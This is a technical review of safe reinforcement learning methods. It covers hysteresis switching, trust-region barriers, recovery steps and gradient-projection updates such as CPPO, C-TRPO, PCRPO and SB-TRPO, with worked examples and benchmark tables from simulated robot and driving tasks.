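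The case for hysteresis is stronger when the estimates are noisy. If the true cost stayed at 25 and each estimate came from 20 fresh episodes, a plain switch would reverse its decision in half of all updates. With an exit level of 20, it would do so in about 21%. But hysteresis also makes each false alarm last longer. At a true cost of 24, a switch that has wrongly entered recovery has only a 19% chance of leaving after the next batch.

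The band must also be wider than a single reward step. With an exit level of 23, the costs in the example would cycle through 23, 26, 25 and 24, and the method would switch as often as before. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) relies on a similar condition, a small enough learning rate, to prove that a soft-switching method never returns to pure recovery after leaving it.

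### Recovery that protects the return

Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined a lower exit level with a different kind of recovery in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, CPPO, first calculates how much more or less likely each action in the batch should become, then trains the policy network to match these targets. When the cost exceeds the limit, CPPO enters recovery and stays there until the cost falls below a lower level, which they call the lower switch cost. They intended the gap between the two levels to prevent frequent switching, and took the idea from bang-bang control, in which a controller alternates between two extreme settings.

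CPPO's recovery update accounts for reward, so it is not strictly a recovery step. The algorithm checks whether any permitted change would bring the predicted cost within the limit without lowering the predicted return. If so, it makes the change that reduces cost the most without lowering the return. If not, it moves back towards the limit in the direction that lowers the return the least.

For example, suppose the direction that lowers cost fastest is 120 degrees from the direction that raises return fastest. A full recovery step in that direction would undo half the return gained by a full reward step. Turning the recovery step 30 degrees, so that it is at a right angle to the reward direction, leaves the predicted return unchanged and still achieves 87% of the cost reduction.

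This protection is strongest early in training, when reward and safety conflict only partly. At the constrained optimum, the directions that improve reward and safety are exactly opposite, so every step that lowers the cost also lowers the return. CPPO can then only limit how much return is lost. A better recovery direction therefore does not remove the need for switching at the limit.

Xuan and colleagues tested CPPO on five simulated robot tasks, with six random seeds on three tasks and four on the others. CPPO met the limit on all five. CPO earned more reward on two tasks but had trouble keeping to the limits. On a task where a simple robot circles within boundaries, they ran CPPO without the recovery update. This version earned more reward, but its cost reached 15 against a limit of 5. The comparison removes the recovery direction and the lower exit level together, so it does not show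 how much either contributes. They have no proof that CPPO converges.

### A barrier inside the trust region

Constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), the method of Milosevic and colleagues, tries to keep the policy from reaching the limit in the first place. An ordinary trust region allows steps of the same size in every direction. C-TRPO adds a barrier term that makes the region narrower in the direction of rising cost as the policy nears the limit. For small steps, the condition on an update is approximately

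KL divergence + βx²/(2m) ≤ δ,

where x is the predicted change in cost, m is the margin between the current cost and the limit, and β sets the strength of the barrier. An update can therefore raise the predicted cost by at most √(2δm/β). With δ = 0.01 and β = 1, this is 0.4 at a margin of 8, 0.2 at a margin of 2 and 0.1 at a margin of 0.5. Steps along the limit, which leave the cost unchanged, can be as long as before.

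In CPO, by contrast, the limit has no effect until a step would cross it. As β approaches zero, C-TRPO turns into CPO. C-TRPO's barrier slows the policy's approach to the limit but doesn't shift the optimum, whereas a fixed penalty for being near the limit would. Milosevic and colleagues prove that with exact values, infinitely small steps and a sufficiently flexible policy, training that starts safe stays safe and the return converges to the constrained optimum.

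In practice, errors in the estimates still push the policy over the limit. The barrier is undefined there, so C-TRPO takes recovery steps with an ordinary trust region. It uses hysteresis to decide when to stop, because a policy that started out unsafe could otherwise get stuck at the limit. The formula above suggests that this happens because a policy that has only just become safe has almost no margin, so the barrier allows almost no further rise in cost. C-TRPO's exit level of 0.8 times the limit, which is 20 for a limit of 25, restores a margin of 5 before reward steps resume.

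They compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each and 10 million steps per run. Four tasks had speed limits and the other four involved navigation. C-TRPO's return was competitive with the best, and its cost regret was much lower than that of the other algorithms with high returns. P3O had the lowest cost regret but earned less reward. The comparison with CPO varies a lot between tasks:

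| Task | Final cost, C-TRPO | Final cost, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 18.8 | 25.1 | 244 | 1,324 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 20.0 | 23.1 | 105 | 1,142 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 20.4 | 25.7 | 1,056 | 3,568 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 12.2 | 16.2 | 186 | 117 |
| Racing car, circle | 21.7 | 23.1 | 1,466 | 2,247 |
| Simple robot, Goal | 29.6 | 28.2 | 2,460 | 2,532 |
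| Simple robot, pushing a box | 27.1 | 28.9 | 2,626 | 2,701 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 36.8 | 33.5 | 6,300 | 6,067 |

On three of the speed-limit tasks, C-TRPO reduced cost regret by 70% to 91% with almost the same return. On the last three tasks in the table, it made hardly any difference, and the final cost exceeded the limit with both methods. Milosevic and colleagues' description of C-TRPO as safe at the end of training is therefore true only of the average over all tasks. The barrier depends on good cost estimates, which are probably harder to obtain where the hazards are scattered at random. On the ant task, cost regret rose with the amount of artificial noise the researchers added to the cost estimates.

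To separate the effects of the barrier and the hysteresis, they ran CPO and C-TRPO with and without hysteresis on all eight tasks. Hysteresis made both algorithms safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the barrier contributed more to reducing cost regret. They varied the exit level only on the ant task, where setting it below the limit seemed to help.

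They attribute the improvement over CPO to slower and less frequent oscillation around the limit. However, cost regret does not measure the number of switches, and it can fall simply because the average cost does, as the worked example above shows. C-TRPO's final cost was indeed lower than CPO's on six of the eight tasks. Comparing C-TRPO with CPO run at a lower limit would help separate the two explanations.

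The primal-dual version of TRPO was also safe on average at the end of these experiments, but its cost swung around the limit more than that of the other safe methods, and it had higher cost regret. To damp such swings, the primal-dual method in *CSPO* scales each correction by the length of the cost gradient, which measures how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), a later paper by the same team as C-TRPO, drops both hysteresis and pure recovery steps. It replaces the barrier with a penalty on any update predicted to use more than 5% of the remaining margin. With exact predictions and a large enough penalty, a policy whose cost is 10 below the limit would still have about half of that margin after 14 updates, and would approach the limit without crossing it. If an error does carry it across,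 the penalty pushes the cost back down while the policy is still trained on reward.

On the same eight tasks, the new method and C-TRPO each finished within the limit on six. But the new method's violations were larger, with final costs of 37.9 on the Goal task and 53.4 on the Button task, compared with 23.3 and 34.0 for C-TRPO.

### What hysteresis gives up

Hysteresis leaves part of the cost allowance unused. Near the optimum, each unit of unused cost lowers the return by roughly the value of the multiplier, λ. For the mixtures of policies B and C, λ is 0.08, so a mean cost of 23 instead of 25 lowers the return from 11.6 to 11.44, or about 1.4%. If λ were 1, the same gap would lower the return by 2.

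Each recovery also lasts longer. In the example with an exit level of 20, the agent takes six recovery steps in a row instead of three, and none of them protects its ability to reach the goal.

CRPO's convergence proof also needs a change when recovery continues below the limit to a separate exit level. The proof relies on every recovery step bringing the policy closer to the best feasible policy, which is guaranteed only while the current policy has the higher cost. If the best feasible policy's cost is exactly at the limit, a recovery step taken between the exit level and the limit can move the current policy away from it. The proof still works if the comparison is with the best policy whose cost is slightly below the exit level, but the guarantee then applies to the return available at that lower cost.

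Setting the exit level in proportion to the limit also makes the band narrower when the limit is low. At 0.8 times the limit, the band is 5 wide for a limit of 25 but only 0.2 wide for a limit of 1. The noise in the estimates may not shrink as quickly, so it may be better to base the width on the standard error. In the example, two standard errors are about 9 with 20 episodes and 2 with 400.

When the limit is zero, an exit level of 0.8 times the limit is also zero, so the switch enters recovery above zero and leaves it at zero, as it would without hysteresis. With a fixed band below the limit, training would never leave recovery, because it can't reach an exit level of −5. A band above zero would allow some violations. C-TRPO's barrier also fails, because no policy has any margin below a limit of zero.

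When the limit is zero, noise can cause missed violations but not false alarms. Costs cannot be negative, so a single unsafe step in the batch proves that the current policy's expected cost is above zero. But if 2% of a policy's episodes contain an unsafe step, a batch of 30 episodes contains none about 55% of the time, and the algorithm returns to maximising reward.

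## What recovery costs in return and exploration

A recovery step makes no use of reward, so a method that takes many of them may learn little about its task. Wagner and colleagues bring this charge against CPO, C-TRPO and similar methods, and say much the same of CRPO. Their argument has four steps:

1. A recovery step reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.
2. Under a strict limit, most updates are recovery steps, because the policy is nearly always over the limit.
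3. The fastest way to reduce cost is often to avoid a whole region instead of learning to act safely inside it.
4. If the reward lies in that region, training ends with a policy that is safe but useless.

The first step is true by definition. The others depend on the task and on how strict the limit is.

### A room that the robot stops entering

Wagner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-state example. A robot stands outside a room that holds a reward of 1. It enters with probability p, and otherwise gets neither reward nor cost. Once inside, it takes an unsafe action with probability q and a safe one otherwise. The return is γp, and the expected cost is proportional to pq. The best policy always enters and never takes the unsafe action, which gives a return of γ at no cost.

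In its exact form, CPO with a limit of zero can never reach zero expected cost. An ordinary update would have to bring the expected cost to exactly zero, which requires p or q to become zero. The KL divergence from a policy that sometimes takes an action to one that never does is infinite, so the trust region excludes such an update and every update is a recovery step.

These recovery steps never raise p. If one did, a step with the same change in q and no change in p would reach a lower cost with a smaller KL divergence, so the original step would not have been the best one. The return therefore never exceeds γ times the starting value of p.

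How much return the robot loses this way depends on how clumsy it is at the start. With γ close to 1 and very small steps, the odds of entering, p/(1 − p), fall to (1 − q₀) times their starting value, where q₀ is the initial q. If p and q both start at 0.5, p falls to 1/3 as q approaches zero. If q starts at 0.9 instead, p falls to 1/11.

Recovery teaches the robot to act safely inside the room, which is a better result than the third step of the argument suggests. But it also makes the robot enter less often, and no later update corrects this, even once the room has become almost perfectly safe.

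The trap occurs only when the limit is exactly zero. If the limit on pq were 0.01, recovery would end as soon as pq fell to 0.01. Later updates could raise p towards 1 while keeping q at or below 0.01. A hard switch with a small tolerance would escape the trap in the same way.

CPO can also leave recovery because of sampling. When p is one third and q is 0.001, more than 99% of 20-episode batches contain no unsafe action. The measured cost of such a batch is zero, so an ordinary update can raise p. In practice, CPO stays in recovery only if it keeps measuring some cost in its batches, which is much more likely on a hard task.

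### Seven tasks with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared 11 methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Five were navigation tasks at level 2, the hardest, with either the simple robot ("Point") or a small car. The other two had speed limits. They trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds per task, and set the cost limit to zero for every method that takes one. Their own method, SB-TRPO, has no recovery phase and accounts for both reward and safety in each update.

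They used two measures suited to a limit of zero. The safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost. The safe reward is the average return over all episodes, counting the return as zero for any episode with a violation. If four episodes each return 10 and one contains a violation, the safety probability is 0.75 and the safe reward is 7.5.

In the table below, each cell gives the safe reward and then the safety probability.

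| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | Primal-dual TRPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | −1.3 / 0.86 | −2.2 / 0.88 | 0.09 / 0.79 | 1.6 / 0.68 |
| Car Goal | −0.73 / 0.82 | −1.9 / 0.89 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 1.4 / 0.66 |
| Point Push | −1.2 / 0.77 | −1.4 / 0.83 | −0.49 / 0.78 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Car Push | −1.3 / 0.93 | −1.2 / 0.88 | −0.19 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.71 |
| Car Circle | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.97 | 11 / 0.81 | 7.5 / 0.99 |
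| Hopper, speed limit | 880 / 1.00 | 4.2 / 1.00 | 72 / 0.60 | 860 / 1.00 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | −3.8 / 0.99 | −18 / 0.97 | 1.3 / 0.33 | 48 / 0.98 |

Car Circle gives the clearest support for the charge, because CPO and SB-TRPO were equally safe there but SB-TRPO earned almost eight times as much safe reward. Point Goal is harder to judge. CPO scored worse than a robot that stood still, which would get about zero because the reward depends on movement relative to the goal. But 32% of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation, compared with 14% of CPO's. Anyone who could not accept violations would reject both policies and might prefer the robot that stood still.

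Negative safe rewards need careful interpretation because violations raise them towards zero. If every one of CPO's episodes on Point Goal had contained a violation, its safe reward would have risen from −1.3 to 0. The ranking is still the same on plain returns, which are −2.5 for C-TRPO, −1.5 for CPO and 2.4 for SB-TRPO.

Videos of the trained policies fit the claim that recovery leads to avoidance. On Car Circle, the car earns most by driving fast around the outer edge of a circle, but it must stay within boundaries. The CPO and C-TRPO cars moved back and forth near the centre, where they collected a little reward and rarely crossed a boundary. On Car Goal, they kept away from the area containing the goals and hazards, while SB-TRPO's car steered slowly around the hazards.

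Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each policy update and the reward gradient. A small step raises the return if this angle is below 90 degrees, leaves it unchanged at 90, and lowers it above 90. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees. To a first approximation, such a step gains 34% to 50% as much return as a step of the same length along the gradient. The updates of CPO and C-TRPO were mostly at around 90 degrees or more, which Wagner and colleagues take as a sign that both methods spent considerable time in recovery.

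This evidence is indirect because the recovery share is inferred from the angles rather than from a count of recovery steps. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so an angle near 90 degrees suggests that an update was mostly unrelated to reward, not that it undid earlier progress.

The safety probabilities give a rough estimate of how often recovery was possible. A batch held 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of Point Goal. If 86% of episodes are free of cost, all 20 are free of cost only about 5% of the time. Nearly every batch therefore showed a violation, even with CPO's final policies. Their average cost of 9.3 was probably too much for a single update to remove. On Car Circle, 99% of CPO's episodes were free of cost by the end of training, so most of the late batches should have shown no cost. Constant recovery can explain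 the low return on Point Goal, but on Car Circle the return must have been lost earlier or for another reason.

### Other explanations for the low returns

The primal-dual results are the main evidence against blaming recovery steps for low reward. Primal-dual TRPO takes no recovery steps, yet its safe reward on the four Goal and Push tasks was only between −0.49 and 0.23. A version of PPO that damps the swings of its multiplier scored −1.8 on Point Goal and −2.7 on Point Push, worse than CPO on both, although its Point Push results varied a lot between seeds. When the cost limit is zero, an ordinary multiplier never decreases, so cost can come to dominate the updates of a primal-dual method too. Too much weight on cost seems able to produce a useless policy whether or not the method has a recovery phase.

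Recovery steps also did no visible harm on the Hopper task, where CPO matched SB-TRPO in both reward and safety. The hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forwards and incurs a cost only above a certain speed. It can stay safe by slowing down and still earn reward, so it loses little by avoiding the dangerous region. This can't be the whole explanation, because CPO did badly on the Swimmer task, which also has a speed limit. C-TRPO scored only 4.2 on Hopper although its recovery step is much like CPO's, likely because its barrier fails when the cost limit is zero.

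Methods with a recovery phase do much better when the limit is above zero, as CPO did on the easier Goal task with a limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues themselves ran some methods with a limit of 15:

| Task | CPO, limit 0 | CPO, limit 15 | C-TRPO, limit 0 | C-TRPO, limit 15 | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 / 0.99 | 8.3 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.97 | 11 / 0.69 | 7.5 / 0.99 |
| Point Push | −1.2 / 0.77 | 0.24 / 0.61 | −1.4 / 0.83 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
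| Point Goal | −1.3 / 0.86 | 0.29 / 0.69 | −2.2 / 0.88 | 1.2 / 0.66 | 1.6 / 0.68 |

On Car Circle, safe reward rose by a factor of about 9 for CPO and about 20 for C-TRPO, which doesn't fit Wagner and colleagues' summary that the easier tasks gained little reward. However, both methods became much less safe, and SB-TRPO remained clearly better on this task if the goal was to have no violations.

On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO in both reward and safety. SB-TRPO's average cost on that task was 18, so the two methods probably incurred similar costs. Much of the gap at a limit of zero may therefore arise because CPO and C-TRPO keep optimising for zero cost, which none of the 11 methods reached. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the remaining violations come partly from rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect every method.

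SB-TRPO also differed from CPO in ways unrelated to recovery. In the main results, it estimated advantages from the actual returns of episodes, while CPO used learned critics. Wagner and colleagues also tested SB-TRPO with critics. With a slightly stronger preference for safety, this version scored 8 on Car Circle and 1.7 on Point Goal and was almost as safe as before, so the critics don't explain the gap on those tasks. On Swimmer, however, using critics reduced the safe reward from 48 to 18 with the stronger preference and to 0.67 without it, so part of SB-TRPO's lead there may come from how it estimates advantages.

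The tuning was also uneven. CPO ran with default settings apart from the limit, while Wagner and colleagues chose SB-TRPO's one new parameter after a small search on these benchmarks. This parameter, set to 0.75 in the main results, is the fraction of the largest possible cost reduction that each update must achieve. At a fraction of 1, SB-TRPO's updates become recovery steps whenever the cost gradient is not zero, so running the same code at 0.75 and at 1 would have isolated the effect of recovery. Wagner and colleagues varied the fraction only between 0.6 and 0.9, where higher fractions gave more safety and less reward.

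CRPO was not among the 11 methods. Wagner and colleagues write that they left it out because code for such switching methods is not publicly available. The original CRPO code may not be public, but OmniSafe includes an implementation. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) also uses CRPO as a baseline on four tasks, two with a limit of 10 and two with a limit of zero. In the two with a limit of zero, a simulated robot had to run without falling, and each fall was a violation. A fall also ends the episode, which stops the robot from earning more reward, so staying upright helps with both reward and safety. Those two tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether CRPO gives up reward for safety.

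The comparison by Wagner and colleagues thus tests recovery as CPO and C-TRPO use it, and provides no direct evidence about a hard switch. CRPO takes recovery steps in more situations than CPO, which should make the problem worse when the cost limit is zero. But its tolerance lets it resume maximising reward while a little cost remains, which is how the robot escapes the trap in the room example.

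### Lost exploration

Recovery can also deprive the agent of information. Suppose recovery has lowered an on-policy learner's chance of entering the room to 1% in each episode. A batch of 20 episodes then contains no visits 82% of the time, and such a batch provides no evidence for the next reward step that the room is worth entering. Recovery can therefore continue to affect exploration after it has ended. Off-policy methods are less affected because their replay buffers may still hold earlier visits.

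The experiments on this problem used penalties or multipliers instead of a switch, so their results apply to recovery steps only by analogy. One of these experiments, in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026), uses a task called MysteryPath, in which an agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can find it by trying squares and remembering which ones failed. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

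In one version of the task, each step off the path also carries a penalty of 1/128, too small to change the best policy. Malegaonkar and colleagues used PPO to train six types of neural network, five with memory and one without, with ten seeds each. The five networks with memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of test episodes without the penalty, but all six had a success rate of zero when it was added.

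Over the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per episode dropped to zero, and episodes ran for the full 128 steps. The agents' actions remained highly random, but the agents moved only among squares that were already safe. Many methods rely on random actions for exploration, but here the randomness was not enough to take the agents beyond those squares.

Even such a small penalty can discourage an agent from trying to reach the goal. Ten falls reduce the return by about 0.08 in total, so attempts with ten falls are worthwhile only if more than about 8% of them reach the goal. An agent early in training probably succeeds less often than that, and it incurs no penalty if it stays on safe squares.

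Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places within an episode. They tried two kinds, and with either one the two best networks succeeded 55% to 59% of the time despite the penalty, about as often as with the bonus and no penalty. One bonus was worth 2.6 times the penalty per step and the other only 0.3 times, so the bonus did not have to outweigh the penalty. Two older types of network, the GRU and the LSTM, succeeded only 13% to 17% of the time with a bonus, probably because they were worse at retaining the path.

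The collapse depended on the agents having somewhere to wait without being penalised. A similar penalty caused no collapse on another task that had no such place. Replacing the penalty with a tiny reward for returning to squares the agents had already visited also caused a collapse, with success falling to 7% or less.

A hard switch would change the incentives in MysteryPath in two opposing ways. During recovery, the reward at the goal would have no influence, so the agent would have a stronger incentive to stay on the safe squares than it does with a penalty. But once the agent stopped falling, its cost would be within the limit and reward updates would resume. These updates ignore cost, so they would not discourage new attempts, whereas the penalty does so throughout training. The agent might still stay where it was if it had never reached the goal, because it would have no reward to learn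 from.

### Exploring under a cost limit

Agents that try to avoid rare but high costs can get stuck in a similar way. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze with two routes to a goal and a cost limit of 5. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 20 when a guard is present, which happens in 15% of episodes, and 2 otherwise. Its average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit. But the limit applies to the average of the worst 5% of episodes, and only the long route satisfies that.

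A primal-dual method designed for such limits found the long route in six of ten runs, but in only three of ten when a guard was present in 10% of episodes. In failed runs, the agent could end up taking neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overestimates of the long route's cost and too little exploration to correct them. The maze already had a small extra reward in one corner to encourage exploration of that route.

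Their remedy is to explore optimistically. They train several estimates of reward and cost. While collecting data, the agent shifts its actions towards those whose reward could be high and whose cost could be low, given how much the estimates disagree. The trained policy remains cautious. With this change, the agent found the long route in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one.

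This kind of exploration doesn't keep the cost incurred during data collection within the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, add that control in a primal-dual method called COX-Q. Where the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q shifts actions towards higher reward, and shortens the shift if it would take the predicted cost over the limit. Where the predicted cost is already too high, COX-Q follows the usual weighted combination of the reward and cost gradients unless this would lower the estimated reward or raise the estimated cost. Li and colleagues say the gradients conflict in that case, and COX-Q uses the closest direction that does neither.

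On five navigation tasks, such conflicts occurred in less than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, and in less than 2% on the box-pushing task. If policy updates conflicted as rarely, the objection to recovery would be stronger, because most recovery steps could also have improved reward without reducing safety.

The figure may not apply directly to policy updates, because COX-Q compares the effects of changing one action in one state, while a policy update combines a whole batch. Most places on the floor have no hazard nearby and so no conflict, but the few near a hazard account for most of the cost gradient. COX-Q also checks for conflicts only where it predicts a cost above the limit, and its predictions were too low early in training, so it may have missed some.

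Li and colleagues consider these underestimates, rather than exploration, the main bottleneck on tasks where costs are rare. In their navigation tests, removing COX-Q's exploration rule, or replacing it with McCarthy and colleagues' rule, made little difference. A hard switch with the same underestimates would take too few recovery steps, the opposite of the problem Wagner and colleagues describe.

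Exploration mattered more in simulated driving, where Li and colleagues set a limit of 0.01 so that conflicts would be frequent. The car had to reach its goal within 60 seconds. They compared COX-Q with a version that explored as McCarthy and colleagues propose, and ran 2,000 test episodes of each scenario:

| Scenario | Collisions, optimistic exploration | Collisions, COX-Q | Timeouts, optimistic exploration | Timeouts, COX-Q |
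|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 97 | 99 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | 18 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | 28 | 21 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q also had about half as many collisions and departures from the road during training on the overtaking task (1,665 compared with 3,215). Each method had only one training run per scenario, so the exact numbers may be partly due to chance. Neither method takes recovery steps, yet the car trained without COX-Q failed to reach its goal in 44% of overtaking tests and was hardly any safer. Changing how the car explored was enough to remove those failures.

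## Updates that serve reward and safety together

A single policy update can sometimes both raise the return and lower the cost, but a hard switch is not designed to find such updates. Several newer methods instead compute updates that account for both reward and safety, and they differ in how much weight they give to reward relative to safety.

Let g_r be the direction in which the return rises fastest and g_s the direction in which the expected cost falls fastest. They conflict when they are more than 90 degrees apart, because a small step along either one then makes the other objective worse.

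### A band around the limit

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first soft switch in this line of work, a modified CRPO called projection constraint-rectified policy optimisation (PCRPO). PCRPO places a band around the cost limit d, from d + h⁻ to d + h⁺, where h⁻ is negative and h⁺ is positive. When the cost is below the band, every update serves reward alone, and when it is above the band, every update is a recovery step. On a walking task with a limit of 40, the band ran from 35 to 45.

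Inside the band, PCRPO follows the average of g_r and g_s if they are at most 90 degrees apart. If they conflict, it first removes from each direction the part that opposes the other:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_s / |g_s|²) g_s

g_s⁺ = g_s − (g_s·g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

The update then follows the average of g_r⁺ and g_s⁺. For a small step size α and an angle θ between the original directions, this step raises the return by about ½α|g_r|² sin²θ and lowers the cost by about ½α|g_s|² sin²θ, so neither objective gets worse.

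The projection matters most when one gradient is much longer than the other. Suppose g_r has length 1, g_s has length 10 and they are 120 degrees apart. Per unit of step size, the plain average lowers the return by 2, while the projected average raises it by 0.375. If both gradients had length 1, the two averages would point in the same direction and the projected one would only be longer.

When g_r and g_s are exactly opposite, the projected update is zero. They are opposite at the constrained optimum, so PCRPO can stop there, which a hard switch with fixed steps cannot do. But PCRPO can also stop elsewhere in the band. In the one-parameter example, where the return is x and the cost is 10x, the directions are opposite everywhere. With a cost limit of 5, a band from 3.5 to 6.5 and steps of 0.2, training from x = 0 stops at x = 0.4, short of the optimum at 0.5. Training from x = 1 stops at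 x = 0.6, where the cost is 6 and no later update brings it down to the limit.

Narrowing the band during training reduces this error. Gu and colleagues tried it on the walking task with a slack of 20 on each side. The cost settled at the band's edge when the band was fixed and at the limit when it narrowed. They describe the slack as shrinking to zero, but the printed algorithm removes 1/T of the current slack at each of T updates, which leaves about 37% of the original slack.

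Gu and colleagues also claim that PCRPO improves at every step and converges to the best performance whenever the angle is below 180 degrees. Their proof assumes exact, smoothly changing gradients and small steps. It uses g_r + g_s as the gradient of performance, so performance is the return minus the expected cost, regardless of the cost limit. By this measure, B ranks first (10 − 5) and C last (12 − 30) among the three policies for the hazard field, whatever the limit. The proof therefore shows progress on one fixed trade-off but does not show convergence to the constrained optimum.

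In Gu and colleagues' experiments, PCRPO earned more reward and incurred less cost than CRPO on the walking task and a humanoid standing-up task. On a hopper task with a speed limit, PCRPO stayed within the limit and earned more reward than three other methods, including primal-dual PPO. They plot these results as curves but don't tabulate final returns and costs.

The comparison with CRPO provides little evidence about accidents, because the cost in the walking task measures how hard the robot drives its motors, and safety updates began only after 640,000 steps. The width of the band also varied between tasks, with slack on each side of 12.5% of the limit for the walker, 25% for the humanoid and 50% for a four-legged robot with a speed limit. On the hopper task, the whole band lay below the limit, from 16 to 25. PCRPO thus replaces CRPO's single tolerance with two numbers that may need tuning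 for each task.

Strict priority survives only above the band. Inside it, reward and safety have equal standing even when the cost is over the limit.

### Larger batches when gradients conflict

*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* presents efficient safe policy optimisation (ESPO), which keeps PCRPO's three modes but varies how much experience it collects for each update. It collects a larger batch when the policy is in the band and the gradients conflict, on the reasoning that a balanced direction is then harder to find. Otherwise, it collects a smaller batch.

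ESPO used between 5.1 and 6.2 million steps on three tasks where CRPO and PCRPO used 8 million. It used 7.3 and 7.6 million on two tasks where three other methods used 10 million. The savings range from 22.5% to 36%, a wider range than the 25% to 29% reported in the paper's abstract. These figures cover whole training runs, so they don't show how much experience each method needed to reach the same performance.

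The algorithm also uses the smaller batches during recovery, when it checks whether the cost has fallen far enough. Cutting a batch by a third raises the standard error of the cost estimate by 22%, which makes mistaken switches more likely.

In the paper's measurements, 99.4% of ESPO's updates worked on reward, apparently counting the blended ones, compared with 35.6% of CRPO's. CRPO therefore spent about 64% of its updates on recovery, far enough above half to suggest that its recovery steps removed less cost than they should have.

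ESPO's convergence theorem also covers PCRPO, which previously had no adequate one. It bounds the shortfall in return and the excess cost at the same 1/√T rate as CRPO's theorem. Like CRPO's, it applies to a randomly chosen policy stored as a table of action probabilities, with an upper slack h⁺ that shrinks as training gets longer. In practice ESPO returns the last policy, which the theorem does not cover.

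### A gradual switch

A band still has edges at which the update changes abruptly. The smoothed switch of Upadhyay and colleagues has none. It moves along

(1 − σ)g_r + σg_s,

where the weight σ follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at the limit, leaving aside the tolerance.

This update settles where the two terms cancel. Near the optimum, that happens at a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which is also the recovery share of a hard switch with plain gradient steps. In the one-parameter example λ is 0.1, so σ settles at 1/11. With σ = 1/(1 + e^(−k(cost − 5))) and a sharpness k of 1, the cost is then 2.7 and the return is 0.27 instead of 0.5. With k = 10, the cost is 4.77 and the return is 0.477. The sharper curve has a smaller steady error, but x starts to oscillate at a tenth of the step size. If λ were above 1, the update would settle above the limit, so a gradual switch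 may permanently violate the limit on the very tasks where safety requires giving up a lot of reward.

Upadhyay and colleagues prove convergence for a simpler curve than the sigmoid. With tolerance ε, its weight is 0 up to an excess of ε/2, then rises linearly to 1 at ε. The guarantee again covers an average of the iterates in convex problems, and its error bound is twice the hard switch's for the same number of steps. With all constants equal to 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 40,000 steps instead of 10,000.

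The sigmoid did better in the experiments than this theory suggests. On random quadratic functions, its error in the objective fell as t^(−4.5), compared with t^(−1.8) for the hard switch. Each method used its best constant step size, and the hard switch needed a smaller one to avoid large oscillations.

Structural Dual Adaptation (2026) applies a similar idea to primal-dual methods by replacing abrupt changes in the multiplier with a continuous response. The smoother multiplier still gives cost a finite weight, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh a rise in cost.

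### Requiring part of the possible cost reduction

SB-TRPO, the method of Wagner and colleagues, has neither a limit nor a band. Every update must achieve a fixed fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, and it may use whatever freedom is left to raise the return. If c* is the lowest expected cost within the trust region around the current policy π_k, the exact update solves

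maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − c*),

with the KL divergence from π_k at most δ. A solution always exists, because the policy with cost c* meets the requirement, so SB-TRPO needs no separate recovery phase. With β = 1, the problem turns into CPO with a limit of zero, including its recovery steps.

The practical algorithm first computes two complete trust region steps: Δ_r, which raises the return as much as possible, and Δ_c, which lowers the cost as much as possible. Let a_r and a_c be the changes in cost that it predicts for them. The update is

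Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c, with μ = (a_r − βa_c)/(a_r − a_c).

The weight μ on Δ_c is the smallest that achieves the required reduction, so it is zero if the reward step alone is enough. The algorithm then shortens the step if the sampled KL divergence is too large or the estimated cost has risen.

For example, suppose β = 0.75, the reward step would raise the cost by 3, and the cost step would lower it by 4. The update must then lower the cost by at least 3. The formula gives μ = (3 + 3)/(3 + 4) = 6/7, and the predicted change in cost is 3/7 − 24/7 = −3.

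The return falls in this example. The two steps have the same length in KL divergence, so the ratio 3/(−4) is the cosine of the angle φ between them, which is about 139 degrees. The same cosine applies to the return. If the reward step would raise the return by R, the cost step would lower it by 0.75R, and the mixture changes it by R/7 − (6/7)(0.75R) = −0.5R. More generally, whenever μ is above zero, the change in return is

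(1 + cos φ − β)R.

With β = 0.75, the return therefore rises only if the two steps are less than about 104 degrees apart. At larger angles, SB-TRPO lowers the return to improve safety, but by less than a pure recovery step would.

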